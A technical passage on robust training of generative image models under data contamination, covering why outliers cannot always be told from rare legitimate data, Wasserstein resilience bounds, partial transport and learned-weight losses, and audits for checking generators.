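| Flow with running score | Average velocity error | Weight falls past a percentile | Images that are easy to predict |

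Once a model has copied the outliers, a GAN's best discriminator scores every sample alike, but the denoising error of a noisy image remains high. A running score can therefore still reduce that image's weight late in training. If every outlier had zero weight and the clean images had equal weights, the squared loss would also recover the clean distribution exactly, which the plain distance does not guarantee.

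Prediction error is a weak sign of contamination because it measures how hard an image is to predict, which has little to do with whether the image belongs in the training set. If an unrelated picture appears thousands of times and the network learns it, $x_t$ reveals both the picture and the noise at late times, so the error there is almost zero. A running score would then rank the picture among the cleanest samples. Kurucu and colleagues acknowledge that corrupted images that are easy to fit can keep a high weight, and they did not test blur. Handwritten digits among photographs, the usual test for robust GANs, could also be hard to detect because their plain black backgrounds are easy to predict.

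Regression makes robust training simpler, because the user only changes a loss or stores one number per image and doesn't have to balance the training of two networks. It is unknown whether regression removes more outliers than a robust GAN, because the two have not been compared on equal terms. With about 5 per cent uniform noise in CIFAR-10, even the ordinary flow model, which is not designed to ignore outliers, had a better FID (9.7) than the WGAN with the range penalty (18.9), so most of the difference in image quality comes from the type of model.

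## Telling outliers from rare but legitimate data

Critic scores, learned weights and denoising errors all measure how unusual a sample is or how hard it is to reproduce. A rare but legitimate image can be just as unusual as an outlier. The training data alone is often not enough to tell them apart, and changing the loss cannot add the missing information.

### Two explanations for the same data

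Suppose that 96 per cent of the training data lie at 0 on a line and 4 per cent at 10, and that up to 4 per cent of the data may be contamination. The points at 10 could be genuine, or they could all be outliers, in which case all the clean data lie at 0. Both explanations predict the same observed distribution, so no amount of additional data would distinguish them. Statisticians call the clean distribution unidentifiable in such a case.

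The two possible clean distributions are $0.04\times10=0.4$ apart in Wasserstein distance. By the triangle inequality, the distances from a generator's output to each of them add up to at least 0.4, so one of the two is at least 0.2. A method can only choose which explanation to favour:

| Model | Share of output at 10 | Error if the cluster is genuine | Error if it is contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
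| Ordinary GAN that copies the data | 4% | 0 | 0.4 |
| Generator that keeps half the cluster | 2% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Ideal flow model with plain distance | 0.6% | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Generator that ignores the cluster | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

The figure for the flow model comes from Heilmann and Ochs's two-point calculation. Copying the data no longer minimises that model's loss, but the solution is the same whether or not the cluster is genuine. Keeping half the cluster minimises the worst-case error, although the share is wrong in either case.

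Knowing that exactly 4 per cent of the data are outliers would not help, because the outliers could all be surplus samples at 0, in which case 4.2 per cent of the clean data would lie at 10. If contamination can also remove clean data, as the total variation model allows, the clean distribution might have had 8 per cent of its mass at 10 and lost half of that mass. The worst-case error is then at least 0.4. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* uses the same kind of argument to derive its general lower bounds. If two possible clean distributions are within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of each other, the worst-case error is at least half the Wasserstein distance between them.

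A better definition of "outlier" would not remove the problem. Fatras notes that many definitions exist and none is universally accepted. One covers observations that are inconsistent with the rest, another covers samples outside a certain ball, and robust transport methods look for samples that take a lot of effort to move. Any of these definitions can include a small legitimate group and miss real mistakes. In his example, a collection of wolf photographs contains some dogs labelled as wolves. If a method transports the collection to a set of dog photographs, the mislabelled dogs take the least effort to move.

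What counts as an outlier can also depend on the purpose. In Gligić and Farahi's test on concrete, the target was strength after 28 days, and samples tested within seven days were the contamination. A builder who wants to know how soon a wall can bear weight would treat the early samples as the target and the 28-day samples as contamination.

In Gligić and Farahi's regression experiment, robust losses helped little when outliers were numerous and clustered. The true line had a slope of 2. With 40 per cent contamination, the average fitted slope was 0.92 for the squared loss, 1.32 for the Huber loss and 1.45 for Tukey's biweight, which ignores errors beyond a threshold. Gligić and Farahi conclude that robust losses can limit the influence of contamination, "but they do not determine the target distribution".

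Information from outside the dataset can quickly settle whether a cluster is contamination or rare but legitimate data. Someone might learn more about the cluster's origin by looking at ten of its images than from a million unlabelled samples. Gligić and Farahi give the example of ancient DNA. Modern human DNA entered old remains during excavation and laboratory work, and can bias ancestry estimates towards the contaminating source. Researchers responded with clean rooms, authentication protocols and methods for estimating the contamination.

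### Resilience and the recovery guarantee

The minimum error is 0.2 here, but it grows with the cluster's distance and would be 20 if the cluster were at 1,000. A useful guarantee therefore has to restrict the possible clean distributions.

For example, the user might know that the clean data have a standard deviation of at most 1. If 4 per cent of them were at 10, their standard deviation would be about 2, so the cluster cannot all be genuine. At most about 1 per cent of the clean data can be at 10, which reduces the minimum error to about 0.05. The hardest case is now a cluster at about 5, the farthest point at which all of it could be genuine, where the minimum error is about 0.1.

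Nietert and colleagues state such limits in terms of resilience. A distribution $P$ is $(\rho,\varepsilon)$-resilient if deleting any fraction $\varepsilon$ of its mass, and rescaling the rest to a total of 1, moves it by at most $\rho$ in Wasserstein distance:

$$W(P,P')\le\rho\quad\text{for every distribution } P'\le\frac{P}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Here $\rho$ is a distance, not the budget for learned weights. Deleting 4 per cent of the bell curve $N(0,1)$ moves it by at most 0.09, which happens when the deletion cuts off one tail. Deleting the genuine cluster at 10 moves the distribution that contains it by 0.4. The radius $r$ in the contamination model of Xu and colleagues measures the same property.

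The guarantee concerns a family of candidate distributions that includes the clean one. Each candidate must be $(\rho,2\varepsilon)$-resilient, with $\varepsilon$ below 1/2. The method picks the candidate with the smallest partial transport distance to the observed distribution. With unlimited data, its error is at most $2\rho$, for the following reasons:

1. The clean distribution is within total variation distance $\varepsilon$ of the observed one, so its partial distance is zero.
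2. The chosen candidate's partial distance must then also be zero, which means that it too is within $\varepsilon$ of the observed distribution.
3. The chosen and clean distributions are therefore within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so they share at least $1-2\varepsilon$ of their mass.
4. Deleting the rest of either one leaves the same shared part. By resilience, each deletion moves a distribution by at most $\rho$, so the two are at most $2\rho$ apart.

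*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* derives the error rates under several restrictions on the clean data. No method can improve on these error rates by more than a constant factor. The numerical columns ignore constants and use $\sigma=1$ and, where the dimension matters, $d=100$.

| Limit on the clean data | Order of the error | $\varepsilon=1\%$ | $\varepsilon=4\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|
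| Mean squared distance from some centre at most $\sigma^2$ | $\sigma\sqrt\varepsilon$ | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Mean fourth power of that distance at most $\sigma^4$ | $\sigma\varepsilon^{3/4}$ | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Standard deviation at most $\sigma$ in every direction | $\sigma\sqrt{d\varepsilon}$ | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Tails no heavier than a Gaussian's in every direction | $\sigma\varepsilon\sqrt{d+1+\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ | 0.10 | 0.41 |

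Lighter tails reduce the error because less of the genuine data can lie far from the centre. The last two rows include the dimension because the limit applies to each direction separately. With a standard deviation of 1 in each of 100 directions, a typical sample is about 10 units from the centre.

With $n$ samples, the bound also includes the typical distance between a clean sample and the distribution it came from, which shrinks only as $n^{-1/d}$. For 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers each ($d = 3{,}072$), that factor is 0.996, so the bound has almost no practical value for raw pixels. If the clean data lie in a subspace of $k$ dimensions, a suitably restricted method can replace $d$ with $k$ in this rate.

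Resilience limits the error from misclassifying a small group of points, but it doesn't establish whether those points are outliers or rare legitimate data. If 1 per cent of the clean data lie 5 units from the rest, a generator that omits that group entirely has an error of only 0.05.

### Why the robust loss has several minimisers

The guarantee fails if the generator is flexible enough to produce both the clean and the contaminated distributions. Both minimise the robust loss, so even perfect optimisation might return the contaminated one. Nietert and colleagues raise this objection to their own method in *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance*.

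In the example, partial transport that may drop 4 per cent of the data gives zero loss to any generator that produces 10 with probability at most 4.2 per cent and otherwise produces 0. The generator that ignores the cluster and the one that copies it therefore both have zero loss.

These minimisers have a simple description. The one-sided partial distance is zero exactly when

$$p_{\text{data}}=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_G+\varepsilon Q$$

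for some distribution $Q$. This is Huber's mixture with the generator's output in place of the clean distribution. The loss therefore cannot distinguish between any of the clean distributions that are consistent with the data and $\varepsilon$. To prefer one of them, a method needs a further assumption or extra information, such as the known outliers that Tian and colleagues give their discriminator.

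Learned weights have the same problem, because the constraints of Balaji and colleagues always allow $W=1$ everywhere, so a generator that copies the data has zero loss. Their recommended budget for 4 per cent contamination, about 0.021, also allows a weight of 0 on the cluster, so a generator that ignores the cluster has zero loss too. The budget limits increases and decreases in weight equally, so it also allows a weight of 2 on the cluster, and a generator that produces twice as many outliers as the data contain has zero loss as well.

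| Share of output at 10 | Wasserstein | Partial transport, data side only | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 8% | 0.4 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.4 |

### Why training may still leave outliers out

In the image experiments, robust GANs mostly avoided the outliers, even though copying them would also have been optimal. Nietert and colleagues suggest this is due to the implicit bias of the optimisation, its tendency to reach one of several equally good solutions. They leave the details to future work.

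A tendency to learn the majority first could be such a bias. In the example, a generator that has learned to produce 0 already has a robust loss of zero, so training doesn't change it. Training also doesn't change a generator that already copies the cluster. The result then depends on where training starts and what the generator learns first.

The implicit-bias explanation could be tested by training a GAN with the ordinary loss until it produces outliers, then switching to the robust loss. If the starting point matters as much as the explanation implies, many of the outliers should remain. If they disappear, something else must be removing them, such as the way the loss behaves on small batches. No one seems to have published this or any other direct test. The autoencoder that learned zeros before twos is only indirect evidence, since it was a different kind of model.

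Even if the explanation is correct, the bias cannot preserve a genuine cluster that the method cannot distinguish from contamination. The two explanations in the example give identical training sets, so with the same random numbers they also give identical generators, which leave the cluster out in both cases or in neither. Robust training can favour a rare group over outliers only if the two differ in some way that affects the loss. A rare kind of photograph may be much closer to the common kinds than pure noise is, but this is not guaranteed.

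### What happens to rare groups

A group is most at risk if it is small enough to fit within the fraction a method can discard, $\varepsilon$, and unusual enough to be discarded first. Nietert and colleagues recommend setting $\varepsilon$ above the contamination level, which adds to the risk. In their CIFAR-10 test, 5 per cent of the images were noise and $\varepsilon$ was 0.07. After dropping every noise image, partial transport could still drop about 1,050 of the 50,000 photographs, or 2.1 per cent. In the tests with 20 per cent contamination and $\varepsilon=0.25$, it could drop more than 6 per cent of the clean images.

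The experiment by Balaji and colleagues on celebrity faces seems to be the only published attempt to measure whether a robust GAN loses a minority group, in this case men. It showed no consistent loss. The appendix mentions no added outliers, so the whole down-weighting budget could have applied to the faces, which makes the result more reassuring. But it is weak evidence about groups that are harder to generate than men's faces. No comparable measurements seem to exist for partial transport, unbalanced transport or the robust flow losses.

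A stronger test would use a group that is both rare and difficult, such as photographs of house numbers making up 1 per cent of a set of handwritten digits. Researchers could train one generator with the ordinary loss and one with the robust loss, then use the same classifier to count house numbers in the output of each. Comparing the two counts would largely cancel the classifier's false alarms. Among 10,000 generated images, a correctly represented 1 per cent group would appear about 100 times, give or take 10, so losing half of it would be obvious. A 0.1 per cent group would appear about 10 times, give or take 3, so researchers could easily miss the loss of half of it.

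### Choosing an unknown contamination fraction

The bend in the partial transport curve does not show whether the cluster is genuine data or outliers. In the example, with a generator that produces only 0, the transport cost starts at 0.4 and falls by 0.1 for each percentage point of data dropped. It reaches zero at 4 per cent and stays there, so the curve bends at the same point whether or not the cluster is genuine.

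The theorem of Nietert and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that outliers are farther away than the diameter of the clean data, which is the greatest distance between any two clean points. The curve then falls at a rate of at least the outliers' distance below the true $\varepsilon$ and at most the diameter above it. To apply the theorem here, a user would need to know whether the diameter is 10 or 0, which is the same as knowing whether the cluster is genuine.

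*Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* gives another rule for estimating $\varepsilon$ when data is unlimited. The estimate is the smallest total variation distance between the observed distribution and any distribution in the permitted family. It never exceeds the true $\varepsilon$, and the error rates in the table above still hold. If the family contains only distributions with a standard deviation of at most 1, the rule gives about 3 per cent in the example. But if the family includes a generator that can copy the data exactly, the rule gives zero. It also can't be applied directly to a finite dataset and a smooth generator, because the total variation distance between them is always 1.

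*Inference via robust optimal transportation* chooses a distance cap from the data instead of estimating $\varepsilon$. The cap reduces the influence of a distant genuine group as much as that of outliers, so it does not separate the two either.

A user who tunes only for image quality, as measured by FID, may choose a setting that discards rare images. FID barely changes when a small group disappears, and in the budget comparison by Balaji and colleagues, it was better with a large budget than with a small one.

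Counting outliers in a random sample avoids these problems if someone can recognise an outlier by looking. For their own method, Gligić and Farahi recommend a small pilot audit to estimate how much the correction varies, then a larger one if needed. They found that extra labels helped a lot at first and less later. The audit size needed generally does not depend on how many kinds of contamination there are.

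Finding rare groups can take a larger audit than estimating $\varepsilon$ does. A random sample of 400 images has a 13 per cent chance of containing no member of a group that makes up 0.5 per cent of the data.

### Checking a generator without clean images

If the only available images are contaminated, a generator gets a better FID by copying the outliers. Counting outliers in the output is again more direct. If someone checks 300 randomly generated images and finds none, the true rate is below 1 per cent with about 95 per cent confidence. It is also essential to compare each known group's share of the output with its share of the clean images in the audit, because a generator that produces only the most common kind of image would pass the outlier count.

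The clean images from an audit could also serve as the reference for FID, but there may be too few of them. FID uses an Inception layer with 2,048 features, and a covariance matrix estimated from fewer images than that cannot capture variation in every direction.

The choice of reference images matters as much as their number. A random audit keeps rare groups in roughly their original proportions. Picking clear, typical examples by hand may leave those groups out, and so may keeping only the images that a robust method weighted highly. A generator that has lost the same groups would then get a better FID than one that still produces them.
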